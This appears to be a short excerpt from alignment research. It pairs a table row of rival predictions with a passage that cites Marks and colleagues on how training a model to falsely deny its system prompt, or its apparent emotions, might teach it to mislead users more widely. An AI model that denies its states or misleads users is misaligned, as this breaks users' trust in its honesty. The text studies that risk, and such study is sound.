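| Train a model to deny emotions that it otherwise expresses | Persona selection: the model also becomes more willing to mislead users about other things | Learned phrase: the denials stay confined to questions about emotions |

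The prediction about denials follows from an argument by Marks and colleagues, who warn that training a chatbot to falsely deny knowing its system prompt would teach the model that the assistant is the kind of character who lies. Training it to deny emotions could have the same effect, because the model might infer that the assistant has emotions and is hiding them. If a model went through such training and stayed as honest as before about everything else, it would be hard to explain the result as the model playing its character badly.
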